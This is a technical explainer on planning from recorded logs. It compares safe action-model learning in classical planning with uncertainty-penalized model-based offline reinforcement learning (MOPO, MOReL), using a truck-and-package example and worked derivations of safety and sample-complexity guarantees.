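# Conservative Symbolic Model Learning and Pessimism in Offline Reinforcement Learning

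## Planning from recorded behaviour, and how a wrong model misleads the planner

Conservative symbolic model learning and pessimistic offline reinforcement learning are two families of methods that choose actions using records of past behaviour. Symbolic model learning is part of automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal. In offline reinforcement learning, the aim is instead to collect numerical rewards. Both kinds of learner receive a log of actions, taken perhaps by a human operator or an older controller, and of what happened after each one. From that log alone, they have to produce behaviour that works the first time it is used.

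The restriction makes sense where a failed trial would do too much harm. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) sets out the symbolic version of the problem and gives the example of tiny robots that deliver drugs inside a patient's body. Such robots probably cannot replan after a failure, which leaves the disease untreated. Driving raises the same difficulty. Logs of competent drivers contain few crashes, and, as *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out, nobody can collect the missing ones on public roads.

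The learner must estimate what untried actions would do, and a planner then searches for the behaviour with the best estimate. This search tends to select behaviour that the learner has overestimated.

### A truck, a package and a missing precondition

Classical planning describes the world with a finite list of variables, and a state gives each variable a value. An action has preconditions, which are the values that must hold before it can be executed, and effects, which are the values it sets. Outcomes are deterministic. The action model consists of the preconditions and effects of all the actions. A planning problem adds an initial state and a goal, which specifies values for only some of the variables. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state satisfying the goal, with each action's preconditions holding when it is executed.

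Stern and Juba's learner sees only trajectories, recorded sequences of states and the actions taken between them, and every trajectory is a success. Their example has one truck, one package and three locations, A, B and C. The truck is at one of the three, and the package is at one of the three or on the truck. In the first log the truck fetches the package from B and delivers it to C:

| Truck | Package | Next action |
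|---|---|---|
| at A | at B | drive from A to B |
| at B | at B | load at B |
| at B | on the truck | drive from B to C |
| at C | on the truck | unload at C |
| at C | at C | (end) |

Loading at B has two preconditions, "truck at B" and "package at B". Both held the one time the log shows the action, so the log fits four possible sets of preconditions: both, either one alone, or none. A learner that favours short descriptions might keep "package at B", because loading changes it, and drop "truck at B". Nothing in the log contradicts this. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) explains in terms of learning theory that logs of successful plans supply only positive examples of a precondition, never a case where the action was impossible.

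Suppose the truck starts at A again and the goal is "package on the truck". In reality, the shortest plan has two steps, driving to B and loading the package. The learned model wrongly allows the truck to load the package at B while standing at A, which removes the driving step. A planner that looks for the shortest plan therefore returns the one-step plan, which fails on execution.

Whether an error of this kind does damage depends on whether it opens a shortcut to the goal. If the goal is changed to "package at C" and only the two drives in the log are allowed, the truck must still pass through B on its way to C. The correct plan and the false plan, which loads before driving, then both take four steps, so the outcome depends on how the planner breaks ties. If the truck can also drive directly from A to C, which is possible in this world but does not appear in the first log, the false plan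 takes only three steps.

A superfluous precondition can only reduce the set of plans available to the planner, while a missing one can only enlarge it. Shortest-plan search therefore tends to avoid errors that make a model too strict and exploit those that make it too permissive. This is why safe learners keep every precondition that the data have not ruled out.

### The same task with rewards and chance

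Reinforcement learning replaces the goal with rewards and allows outcomes to be random. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. Its return is the discounted sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

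In offline reinforcement learning, as *MOReL* (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2020) defines it, the learner has a fixed set of records (s, a, r, s′) and cannot interact with the environment any further. Some methods estimate Q-values directly from these records. Others fit a dynamics model, usually a neural network that predicts the next state and often the reward, and then optimize a policy inside that model.

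The truck example fits this frame too. If reaching "package on the truck" earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, and γ is 0.9, then driving first and loading second has a return of 0.9 because the reward comes one step later. Under the wrong model, loading from A has a Q-value of 1, but its true value is 0 if a failed action ends the run. The planner therefore chooses the false plan again, by a margin of 0.1.

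Reinforcement learning researchers call it model exploitation when an optimizer settles on behaviour that looks good only because the model is wrong about it. Kidambi and colleagues observed this on simulated walking and running tasks when they fitted a dynamics model to a fixed log and improved a policy inside it with no safeguard. On two of the four tasks, Hopper and HalfCheetah, the policy's return in the actual environment could fall quickly after a few hundred steps of optimization. Before it degraded, the unguarded method still often did as well as the best earlier offline methods that used no dynamics model.

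### Why the best estimate is too high

The truck's model has a specific gap, but a planner's chosen plan can do worse on average than estimated even when every estimate is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), a paper on decision analysis, described this effect.

Suppose that ten plans are equally good, and that an evaluator estimates the value of each with an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero. Although each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, the highest of the ten exceeds the true value by 1.54 standard deviations on average. If each plan is worth 100 and the errors have a standard deviation of 10, the highest estimate will average about 115.

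Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reprints Smith and Winkler's figures for smaller sets of options: 0.56 standard deviations for two, 0.85 for three and 1.03 for four. The figure keeps growing as options are added, but more and more slowly, reaching about 2.5 for a hundred options and about 3.2 for a thousand.

The effect does not depend on the bell curve, and Ben-Haim gives a short proof. Write V(i) for the estimated value of plan i and μ(i) for its true value. Let i* be the plan with the highest estimate and b the plan that is truly best. Then V(i*) ≥ V(b), because the planner chose i*, and μ(i*) ≤ μ(b), because b is best. Subtracting gives

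V(i*) − μ(i*) ≥ V(b) − μ(b).

Which plan is truly best does not depend on the errors, so if the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, the overestimate of the chosen plan, therefore averages at least zero.

The overestimate shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the best one is then often chosen for its value rather than for an error in its estimate. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that this reduction is smaller than the original paper stated. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22, even though the best option is chosen 73% of the time. The overestimate also shrinks when the estimates share errors, because an error that raises all of them together does not favour any one option.

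In the ten-plan case the disappointment does no harm, since every plan was worth the same. Losses occur when some estimates are much noisier than others, which is normal when planning from a log. Suppose the log covers ten plans well, each worth 1, with estimation errors of standard deviation 0.1, and barely covers other plans, each worth 0, with errors of standard deviation 1. If the search considers one poorly covered plan, that plan gets the highest estimate about one time in eight. If it considers ninety, their highest estimate averages about 2.5, against 1.15 for the well-covered plans, and the planner picks a worthless plan practically every time.

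### What the log leaves out

Logs leave out many possible state-action pairs. The truck world has 12 states and, counting only drives between different places, 12 actions, so there are 144 state-action pairs. The action is possible in 30 of them, and the first log contains four of those 30. Loading from A is not among the four, although the state it starts from (truck at A, package at B) appears in the log's first row. Coverage therefore depends on states and actions together, and a model can still be wrong about a new action in a familiar state.

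In reinforcement learning the gap also changes with the policy, because the policy determines which states the agent visits and therefore where its estimates have to be right. Kidambi and colleagues call this distribution shift, and note that it grows during learning as candidate policies depart further from the one that produced the log. A policy can only improve on the logged behaviour by differing from it. Qu and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma for driving. A planner can hardly do better than the recorded drivers if it stays within the coverage of the data, but when it searches outside that coverage, it favours the manoeuvres whose value the model overestimates. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off between generalizing beyond the data and resisting such errors as a fundamental challenge for offline methods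 that use a dynamics model.

### Searching harder

More computation normally improves a plan, but it can make the plan worse when the model is flawed, because a longer search examines more candidates and is more likely to find one that the model overrates. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect on neural networks that predict the consequences of actions as compressed image features. Their main planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples again around those, and repeats. They executed its plan after every round.

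On a task where an agent must pass through a door between two rooms, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds of search. It dropped to 0.39 after 30 rounds and 0.28 after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. Tian and colleagues also measured how much of a predicted difference in cost between two candidates was reflected in their true costs. The average was 85% at round 10 but only 44% at round 20, so by then the planner was selecting mostly on prediction error.

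The team traced the error to the released training data, where the stored positions moved half as far per action as the images showed. The model therefore learned to underestimate how far each action moves the agent, and the failing plans used actions that were too large. When the team corrected the positions and fine-tuned the model on them, success after 30 rounds rose from 0.39 to 0.82, which is good evidence that the failures came from the model rather than from long searches in themselves.

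*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) supports the same reading with a different kind of error, in a learned reward. It compares planners that score candidates with a learned reward against planners that use the true one. Harder search with the learned reward lowered the return on every task but one. With the true reward, harder search maintained or raised the return on every task but one.

More search can help a planner as well as harm it. Of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested, seven failed between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved, but the other six lost at most 8%. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports that on Push-T, a task of pushing an object into place, a wider search raised the success rate of a single plan from 12.5% to 67.4% with the scoring unchanged. A planner that has barely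 searched has plenty to gain from searching more. The danger comes later, and its size depends on whether the model contains an error that the planner can exploit. The paper also reports that replanning along the way helps, sometimes by a lot, but an agent can only replan if it survives its first mistake.

### Why accurate predictions are not enough

A model can predict held-out data accurately and still mislead a planner. Tests on held-out data measure the model's error on cases that were not selected for their predictions. The planner, however, selects the candidate with the best predicted outcome, so it depends on the model's error for that candidate, often in a region with no held-out data.

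*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration. It simulates the assignment of refugees to cities in a setting where no policy can raise employment above what random assignment achieves. The standard method, which fits a model, optimizes the assignment and then uses a model to evaluate the result, still reported gains of around 60%. Published estimates of the gains in the real problem range from 22% to 75%. Those gains may be real, and one of the teams behind these estimates has since established gains by a method that does not depend on a model. But the standard method would have reported large gains even if there were none.

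Their theoretical examples show why the common defences fail. Optimizing with one half of the data and evaluating with the other removes the purely random part of the overestimate, as in the ten-plan example, but not the systematic error. A model that is too simple for the world, or one smoothed to avoid overfitting, can be accurate on the historical distribution and badly biased on the cases that a new policy produces. Both halves of the data then yield models with the same bias, so evaluating with the second model does not reveal the error in the first.

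Work on neural world models gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of one model whose one-step prediction errors differ by up to a factor of seven. On longer tasks, planning with the two most accurate versions did worse than taking random actions, but the versions also took different amounts of history as input, which may be part of the cause. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) attributes this kind of result to a poor measure of distance to the goal. With a better measure, the most accurate model produced the best long-range plans. Greater accuracy can therefore help planning, but a low average error does not guarantee that the particular plan a search returns will work.

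Safe action-model learning and offline reinforcement learning both respond by treating whatever the log doesn't support with caution. A safe learner withholds the doubtful action from the planner, while an offline method lowers the action's reward or estimated value. The two approaches are similar enough to suggest a single principle, and three questions test it. Do they prevent the same failure, given that some reinforcement learning methods also have errors that spread when one value estimate is used to compute another? Do they guarantee the same thing? And how many good plans does the planner miss because of this caution?

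## The symbolic approach: allow an action only where the data prove it applicable

In the truck world, a learner dropped "truck at B" from the preconditions of loading, and the planner then produced a plan that fails. Stern and Juba prevent this with a learner that treats every fact as a precondition until a log contains a case where the action succeeded without it. An ordinary planner then searches the resulting model, and any plan it finds is guaranteed to work if the world meets a few assumptions. Later papers call the method safe action model (SAM) learning.

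### The rules, run on two logs

A fact is a variable together with a value, such as "truck at B". The truck world has seven facts, three for the truck and four for the package. The learner follows three rules:

1. Start by giving each action every fact as a precondition, and no effects.
2. For each recorded use of the action, delete every precondition that did not hold just before it.
3. For each recorded use, add as an effect every fact that held just after the action but not just before it.

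No state satisfies the initial preconditions, because the truck cannot be at both A and B, so an action that never appears in the logs stays unusable. The first time an action appears, rule 2 reduces its preconditions to the facts that hold in the state where it was taken. Each further appearance removes the preconditions that do not hold in the new state. In set notation, if the logs record action a leading from state s to state s′, the learned preconditions are the intersection of all such states s. The learned effects are the union of all the differences s′ \ s, the facts in s′ that are not in s.

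The first log is the delivery from B to C described earlier. Suppose that in a second log the truck drives from A to B and then to C while the package stays at A.

| Action | Preconditions after the first log | Preconditions after both logs | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| drive from A to B | truck at A, package at B | truck at A | truck at B |
| load at B | truck at B, package at B | truck at B, package at B | package on the truck |
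| drive from B to C | truck at B, package on the truck | truck at B | truck at C |
| unload at C | truck at C, package on the truck | truck at C, package on the truck | package at C |

After the first log, the model already excludes the false plan of loading at B while standing at A. But it permits only the four state-action pairs in the log. It still requires the package to be at B before driving from A to B, even though the package's location doesn't affect driving.

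The second log removes that requirement, along with the similar one for driving from B to C. The model now permits 10 of the 30 state-action pairs that are actually possible, including four that appear in neither log. For example, if the truck starts at A with the package already on board, the planner can now have it drive to B, drive to C and unload. With the first log alone, the model would have permitted no action in that starting state. The logs contain no information about the direct road from A to C, so the planner still misses the shorter plan.

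### Why no plan can fail

Stern and Juba call an action model safe if, whenever it permits an action in a state, the action is applicable there and leads to exactly the state the model predicts. A plan made with a safe model cannot fail. Its first action is applicable and leads to the predicted state, so the next action is applicable too, and so on until the goal.

The action is applicable because any state that satisfies the learned preconditions also satisfies the true ones. Every recorded action succeeded, so its true preconditions held each time it was taken. Rule 2 deletes only facts that were absent at least one of those times, so it never deletes a true precondition.

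We can prove that the predicted result is correct by taking any state s in which the learned model permits action a and checking each variable x in turn.

- **The logs contain a change of x by a.** Only an effect can change a variable, so setting x to the new value is a true effect of a. Effects are the same every time, and rule 3 has added this one to the model. Model and world therefore agree on x.
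- **Action a never changed x, and x had the same value v in every recorded use.** Then "x = v" is still a learned precondition, so x equals v in s, and the model predicts that it will stay v. The real action may have an effect on x that the logs hide. But x was v after every recorded use, so that effect could only set x to v, which it already is.
- **Action a never changed x, and x had different values in different uses.** Suppose x was v before and after one use, and w before and after another. An effect on x would have produced the same value both times, so a has no effect on x. The model leaves x alone and so does the real action, whatever value x has in s.

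Driving from A to B illustrates both kinds of unchanged variable. In the first log, the package was at B throughout the drive, so the learner cannot rule out that driving to B puts the package there. The model is still safe because it permits the drive only when the package is already at B. In the second log, the package stayed at A, so the drive cannot have an effect on it, and the learner can safely drop the precondition that the package be at B.

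Stern and Juba's proof does not distinguish the two kinds of unchanged variable. They state that the value of any such variable must be a learned precondition, which is true only if the logs contain a single value for it. The theorem still holds, because an unchanged variable with several recorded values cannot be an effect. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, avoid the problem by starting from the true effects. If the learner has missed a true effect, that fact must have held before every recorded use of the action, because otherwise rule 3 would have added it. The fact is therefore a learned precondition, so it already holds wherever the model permits the action.

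### The most that the logs can prove

Even a cleverer learner could not be less strict and equally safe. The reason lies in the set of all models that agree with the logs, called consistent models. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) describes this whole set. A set of effects is consistent with a recorded step from s to s′ exactly when it includes every fact in s′ \ s and no fact outside s′.

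After the first log, loading at B must have the effect "package on the truck". It may also have the effect "truck at B", which would have changed nothing because the truck was already there. With two possible sets of effects and four possible sets of preconditions, eight descriptions of the action fit the log. The safe learner takes the strictest preconditions and the fewest effects. Wherever this description permits loading, all eight permit it and predict the same result.

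Juba and colleagues prove that no model that can be shown to be safe from the logs permits more than the learned one. Suppose a learner permitted an action in a state that lacks one of the preconditions kept by rule 2. That fact held in every recorded use of the action, so some model consistent with the logs has it as a true precondition. Under that model, which may be the correct one, the action would fail. The true action model is safe and permits more, but the learner cannot identify it from the logs.

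The strongest argument for the method is that its caution follows from the data and the language used to describe actions, with no parameter to tune. Stern and Juba note that optimistic guesses make sense for a learner that can experiment, because it can learn from a failed action where its model is wrong.

### How many logs are enough

The learned model is safe after any number of logs, however they were chosen, but with no logs it is safe only because it permits no actions. No finite number of logs guarantees that the learner will find the complete model, since some action might be missing from all of them. Stern and Juba therefore ask how often the learned model will fail on a solvable problem. They assume that the recorded problems, each with a successful trajectory, are drawn independently from an unknown distribution, and that new problems come from the same distribution.

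Let |A| be the number of actions, |X| the number of variables and d the largest number of values that any variable can take. The theorem gives a sufficient number m of trajectories:

m ≥ (2 ln d) · |A| / ε · (|X| + log₂(2|A| / δ))

With that many logs, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that a complete planner using the learned model will solve a new problem with probability at least 1 − ε. This property is called approximate completeness. The δ allows for an unlucky set of logs, and the ε allows for an unusual new problem.

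The truck world has 12 actions, 2 variables and d = 4. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 2 × 1.386 × 12 / 0.1, or about 333. The bracket is 2 + log₂ 480, or about 10.9, so the product is about 3,630 trajectories.

The proof deals separately with the two ways a model can be too strict: it may lack an action, or an action's preconditions may be too demanding.

Missing actions matter only if they are common. An action is common if a random trajectory includes it with probability at least ε/(2|A|), which is 1 in 240 for the truck. The rarer actions together can affect at most |A| × ε/(2|A|) = ε/2 of the problems. The probability that m independent trajectories all lack a particular common action is at most (1 − ε/(2|A|))^m ≤ e^(−εm/(2|A|)). If m is large enough to bring this below δ/(2|A|), the probability of missing at least one common action is below δ/2. In the truck example this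 takes about 1,480 trajectories.

The other step concerns preconditions. A set of learned preconditions is inadequate if more than ε/2 of trajectories would include a common action in a state where those preconditions forbid it. A single such trajectory among the learner's m logs would have deleted the offending precondition, so the learner ends up with any given inadequate set with probability at most (1 − ε/2)^m. Each action may require one of d values for each variable, or none, so there are at most (d + 1)^(|X||A|) possible sets of preconditions. The product of these two figures bounds the probability of ending up with any inadequate set at all, and m must be large enough to make this product less than δ/2. For the truck, about 850 trajectories are enough. Stern and Juba count only d options per variable, leaving out the option of no condition. The slip makes no difference here, but with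 many variables their proof needs a somewhat larger constant.

If both steps succeed, then with probability at least 1 − ε the demonstrator's solution to the new problem uses only known actions in permitted states. That solution is then a plan in the learned model, so the planner will find it or another one. The guarantee does not cover problems the demonstrator failed to solve.

The bound is attractive because it grows with the number of variables rather than the number of states. Thirty yes-or-no variables make about a billion states, but the learner never has to visit most of them. It only needs examples varied enough to rule out irrelevant conditions.

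When a planner using the safe model finds no plan, the problem may be unsolvable or the model may be too strict. Stern and Juba give a formula for the probability that such a problem is solvable. If 90% of new problems are solvable and the planner misses 10% of those, it will find no plan for 19% of all problems, made up of the 10% that are unsolvable and 9% that are solvable. Almost half of its negative answers would then be wrong. Aineto and Scala add a second model, built from the optimistic end of the set of models consistent with the data. If no plan exists under the optimistic model either, the problem is unsolvable. Recorded failures can improve the optimistic model but cannot make the safe one less strict.

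### Why practice needs far fewer

The learner can learn the entire truck world from a single trajectory of 18 steps. The truck loads the package at A, drives to B and unloads, then loads again, drives to C and unloads. Next it loads at C, drives to A, back to C, to B and to A, and unloads. These 12 steps include loading and unloading at every location and all six drives with the package on board. The truck then repeats the six drives with the package left at A. Every drive has now occurred with the package in two different places, so the learner drops the package's location from the preconditions of driving. Each load or unload action needs only one example, because the two facts that remain in its learned preconditions after that example are both true preconditions.

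The theorem requires 3,630 trajectories because it covers every distribution of problems, including those in which an important action appears only once in 240 trajectories. It also counts each trajectory as one piece of evidence, regardless of length, and adds up the failure probabilities of about 10¹⁶ possible precondition assignments without accounting for overlap. In ordinary logs, most actions appear often and the irrelevant variables keep changing, so the learner drops unnecessary preconditions quickly.

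Logs can also lack variety. Mordoch and colleagues tested a numeric version of the learner on Rovers, a planetary exploration domain with 26 kinds of yes-or-no fact. Even after 80 trajectories, the learned model allowed a rover to send rock data only if it also carried equipment for analysing soil. More logs of rovers that all carried this equipment would not have removed the condition.

### One action for all trucks and places

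The truck world has twelve actions only because it lists each drive, loading and unloading separately. Planning languages usually describe a single action with parameters, such as "drive truck t from place x to place y", which researchers call a lifted description. Juba and colleagues extended the rules to lifted actions in 2021. Their learner replaces the objects in each recorded fact with the action's parameters. If truck 1 was at A before it drove from A to B, the fact becomes "truck t is at place x".

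One recorded drive now provides evidence about driving between any pair of places. The package's location is immediately irrelevant, because a precondition can mention only objects that have a role in the action, and the package has no role in driving. Juba and colleagues' learner gets a correct description of driving from a single trajectory in which the truck drives twice.

The translation is unambiguous only if each role belongs to a different object. If an action with roles x and y has been recorded only with the same object in both, and that object changed, the change may be an effect on x, on y or on both. Juba and colleagues extend the algorithm to permit the action only where all the remaining possibilities lead to the same result. The extended algorithm is still safe, but in the worst case it produces exponentially many versions of an action.

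The lifted bound does not depend on the number of objects. For a truck world with ε = δ = 0.05, Juba and colleagues calculate that 324 trajectories are enough. Their count omits facts about where a package is, which are needed for the loading action, and including them raises the figure to 412. Under the 2017 formula, the same settings require about 7,260 trajectories with three places and about 149,000 with ten, while the lifted figure would stay at 412.

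They also tested the learner on twelve domains from the International Planning Competition, including Sokoban, the Tower of Hanoi and a transport domain with up to 3,600 separate actions. They gave it one recorded step at a time until it had the correct model. One trajectory was enough in eleven domains, and the twelfth, Parking, required two. The learner needed from 1 step, for a sliding-tile puzzle, to 72 steps. FAMA, a learner that looks for a consistent model but does not guarantee safety, never needed fewer steps and often needed more. On the largest version of Floortile, in which robots paint a floor, FAMA needed 52 steps and the safe learner needed 16.

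Juba and colleagues tested the learner under favourable conditions. They chose domains in which a different object fills each role, and the logs were complete and free of errors. They also knew the true model, so they could see when the learner had reached it. A user with only the logs would not know when to stop collecting data. If the user stops too early, the planner may find fewer plans, but those it finds will still be safe. The results also show that typical planning domains need far less data than the worst-case bound.

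### Quantities such as fuel

Deleting facts one by one does not work for a variable such as fuel, because the exact level rarely repeats. Mordoch and colleagues instead use the convex hull of the recorded values, which is the smallest region that contains those values and every straight line segment between two points in the region. If the logs contain drives with 20 and with 50 litres of fuel, the learner permits driving with any amount in between.

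The method assumes that an action's true numeric preconditions are linear inequalities, such as "fuel is at least 10". The states that satisfy them form a convex region. This region contains every state in which the action was recorded, so it also contains the convex hull of those states. The learned precondition allows the action only inside this hull, so it is safe. To learn the effects, the method fits a linear formula to the recorded changes.

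The basic version does not allow an action with n numeric variables until it has n + 1 observations that do not all lie in a flat subspace of fewer than n dimensions (a line when n = 2, a plane when n = 3). An improved version, N-SAM*, allows each action after one observation, though at first only in the state observed. Mordoch and colleagues prove that no safe learner can allow more from the same logs.

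The numeric learner has no counterpart to the theorem on approximate completeness, and for some kinds of precondition none can exist. If an action is possible when fuel is below one threshold or above another, any gap between two recorded fuel levels might be the forbidden range, so a safe learner can never permit a level it has not seen. A similar problem arises with a single linear inequality over two variables. If the recorded combinations of fuel and cargo weight all lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any new point on the circle from all the old ones, so the learner must reject the new point however many points it already has. *Learning Safe Numeric Action Models* (Mordoch, Juba and Stern, 2023) derives both results from earlier theorems about learning from positive examples alone. Separate limits on each variable form the largest class of numeric preconditions known to avoid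 the problem.

These are also worst cases, and benchmark problems are easier. With at most 51 trajectories, the 2023 learner produced models that solved more than half of the test problems in every domain except Rovers, where they solved 38%.

### What the proof assumes

The safety proof holds only if the true model can be expressed in the language, the logs record every relevant variable without error, and each action has the same effects every time. Juba and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for video games and other digital environments, and for warehouses with reliable sensors.

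The language assumption matters most because it lets the learner generalize. In the truck example, two drives, one with the package at A and one with it at B, were enough to permit driving with the package at C. This is valid if a precondition must be a list of facts that all hold. But if the real rule is "the package is at A or at B", the learner deletes both facts because neither held in both drives, and it then permits a drive with the package at C, which will fail.

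A richer language fixes this. If the learner's initial list also includes every either-or condition of up to k facts, "package at A or at B" stays on the list after both logs and the model remains safe. However, a longer list takes more data to narrow down. Even adding negative facts increases the data needed. "Package not at C" was true in both logs, so a learner whose language includes it would keep it as a precondition of driving until a log contained a drive with the package at C. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) extends the approach to effects that occur only under certain conditions, which the original language also can't express.

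Errors in the logs can also break the guarantee. If one row places the truck at A when it was loading at B, rule 2 deletes "truck at B" from the preconditions of loading. The false plan from the original example becomes possible again, and no later log will restore the precondition. Juba and colleagues believe the method can handle random recording errors if their rate is known or is the same for every fact, but safety would then hold only with high probability.

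Missing values in the logs are easier to handle than wrong ones, as long as the learner knows which values are missing. *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability* (Le, Juba and Stern, 2024) gives two algorithms that stay safe when the logs leave out parts of some states. One of them applies the rules only to facts whose values are known immediately before and after the action. But if a variable was never recorded, such as a key that the truck needs, no rule can keep it as a precondition.

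Random effects remain a difficulty, because a grip that slips once in fifty attempts may look reliable in a short log. In *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, Juba and Stern (2022) therefore aim only for a probability of reaching the goal almost as high as the demonstrator's. Deng and Juba (2026), in *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning*, allow random effects that change several variables together.

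## The penalty approach: charge for uncertainty in a learned dynamics model

The safe learner can reason about untried states because its language limits what a precondition can be. Nobody has a comparably simple language for a robot's joints, motors and contacts with the ground, so reinforcement learning researchers usually fit a neural network to the log. The network predicts an outcome for every state and action, whether or not the log supports the prediction, and there is no proof that the prediction is correct.

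*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the dynamics model is uncertain. *MOReL* (Kidambi and colleagues, 2020) is similar, but ends the simulated run there and gives it a low reward.

Both groups want the policy to go wherever the model is reliable, including beyond the recorded data, and to be penalised where the model is uncertain. They were arguing against earlier offline methods that kept the learned policy close to the recorded behaviour. Such a policy cannot take advantage of the fact that a model can be accurate in unrecorded states that resemble recorded ones.

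Yu and colleagues also give reasons to trust a dynamics model more than a Q-value learned directly from the log. The model learns from every recorded transition, even when rewards are rare. It also learns from observed outcomes, whereas Q-values usually come from bootstrapping, which updates one value estimate from another. Their results fit this view, since the model-based method they started from scored higher than a standard Q-value method on 11 of 12 benchmark datasets when neither had a safeguard.

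### From model error to a charge on the reward

Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π in the real environment, and Ĵ(π) its expected return in the learned model. The learner can compute only Ĵ(π), so Yu and colleagues begin by bounding the difference between the two.

Write V(s) for the return that π would really collect from state s onwards. When the policy takes action a in state s, the model and the real environment may lead to different next states s′. The resulting difference in value is

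G(s, a) = (average of V(s′) under the model) − (average of V(s′) in reality).

Now imagine a run that follows the model for its first j steps and reality from then on. With j = 0 the run is entirely real, and as j grows it becomes entirely simulated. Raising j by one replaces a single real transition with a simulated one, which changes the expected return by γ^(j+1) times the average of G at that step. Adding up all these changes gives

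Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ · E[G(s₀, a₀) + γG(s₁, a₁) + γ²G(s₂, a₂) + …],

where the states are the ones that π visits inside the model.

The learner doesn't know V, but it can limit its size. If no reward is larger than r_max in absolute value, V is never larger than c = r_max / (1 − γ). It follows that |G(s, a)| ≤ c · d(s, a), where d(s, a) adds up, over all next states, the absolute difference between the predicted and the true probability. (Yu and colleagues' appendix defines the distance as half this sum, in which case c has to double.)

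The true probabilities are unknown as well, and at this point the derivation needs its main assumption. There must be a function u(s, a), available to the learner, that is at least as large as d(s, a) for every state and action. Given such a function, the method sets λ = γc and replaces the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) − λu(s, a).

Let ε(π) be the expected discounted sum of u along π's path through the model. The policy's penalized return is then Ĵ(π) − λε(π), which by the steps above never exceeds the true return J(π).

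MOPO picks the policy π̂ with the highest penalized return. The main theorem compares π̂ with every other policy π:

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λε(π).

The bound holds because the true return of π̂ is at least its penalized return, which is at least the penalized return of π, Ĵ(π) − λε(π). Since Ĵ(π) is at least J(π) − λε(π), the true return of π̂ is at least J(π) − 2λε(π). The factor of 2 appears because the model may underestimate π's return by up to λε(π), and the penalty then subtracts the same amount again.

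So π̂ is nearly as good as any policy that stays where u is small. The policy that produced the log should be one of these, since the model learned from its data. If the optimal policy is also one of them, MOPO comes close to the optimum. In the truck example, the false plan scored only 0.1 higher than the correct one, so any penalty above 0.1 for loading at B while standing at A would have made the planner choose to drive first, provided that the correct plan had no penalty.

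The theorem helps protect against model exploitation only if u is large where the model is wrong and small where it is right. Setting u = 2 everywhere is always valid, because d never exceeds 2, but this constant penalty lowers every policy's return by the same amount. The optimizer would therefore choose the same policy as it would with no penalty, and exploit the same model errors. The theorem would still hold, but its guarantee would be too weak to rule anything out.

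### What MOPO runs in practice

Yu and colleagues have no such u for a neural network, and they acknowledge that their substitute lacks a theoretical guarantee. They train seven networks on the log and keep the five that best predict 1,000 held-out transitions. Each network predicts the next state and reward and also outputs a standard deviation. They use the largest of these standard deviations as u.

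The algorithm starts from a recorded state, lets the policy act inside the model for one or five steps, subtracts λu from each predicted reward, and trains the policy on the results mixed with a few real transitions. Prediction errors have little time to build up because every rollout is short and begins in a real state.

With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the theoretical λ is 99, so a difference of only 0.01 between predicted and true probabilities produces a penalty about as large as the maximum reward for a step. In the benchmark experiments, λ was between 0.5 and 5. These values are not directly comparable with 99, because the u used in practice measures spread in the predicted state rather than a difference in probabilities. The practical method takes the form of its rule, a reward minus a penalty, from the theory.

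Yu and colleagues chose λ and the rollout length for each dataset by trying several combinations and reporting the one with the best final performance. Kidambi and colleagues set their parameters the same way. Measuring final performance means running the policy in the real environment, which a strictly offline learner cannot do. Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024) note in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* that offline algorithms in general are still allowed a limited number of such tests. No such tests would be available for the tiny medical robots in the first example.

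Removing the penalty had mixed effects. On one HalfCheetah dataset, the average return was almost the same without it (6,409 against 6,406), but returns varied far more between runs. On a Walker2d dataset, the return fell from 1,916 to 1,421, but the variation between runs was about as large as the drop. The penalty mattered far more on tasks whose rewards differed from those in the log. Yu and colleagues also tried using the model's true error, calculated using the simulator, as the penalty. This raised the HalfCheetah return to 6,984, so better estimates of uncertainty would have helped somewhat.

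### MOReL and the HALT state

MOReL divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the learner can guarantee that the model's predicted distribution of next states is within a distance α of the true one, and unknown otherwise. Kidambi and colleagues stress that the division depends on what the learner can guarantee. The model may be perfectly accurate on an unknown pair, just as the truck could have taken the direct road that the safe learner ruled out.

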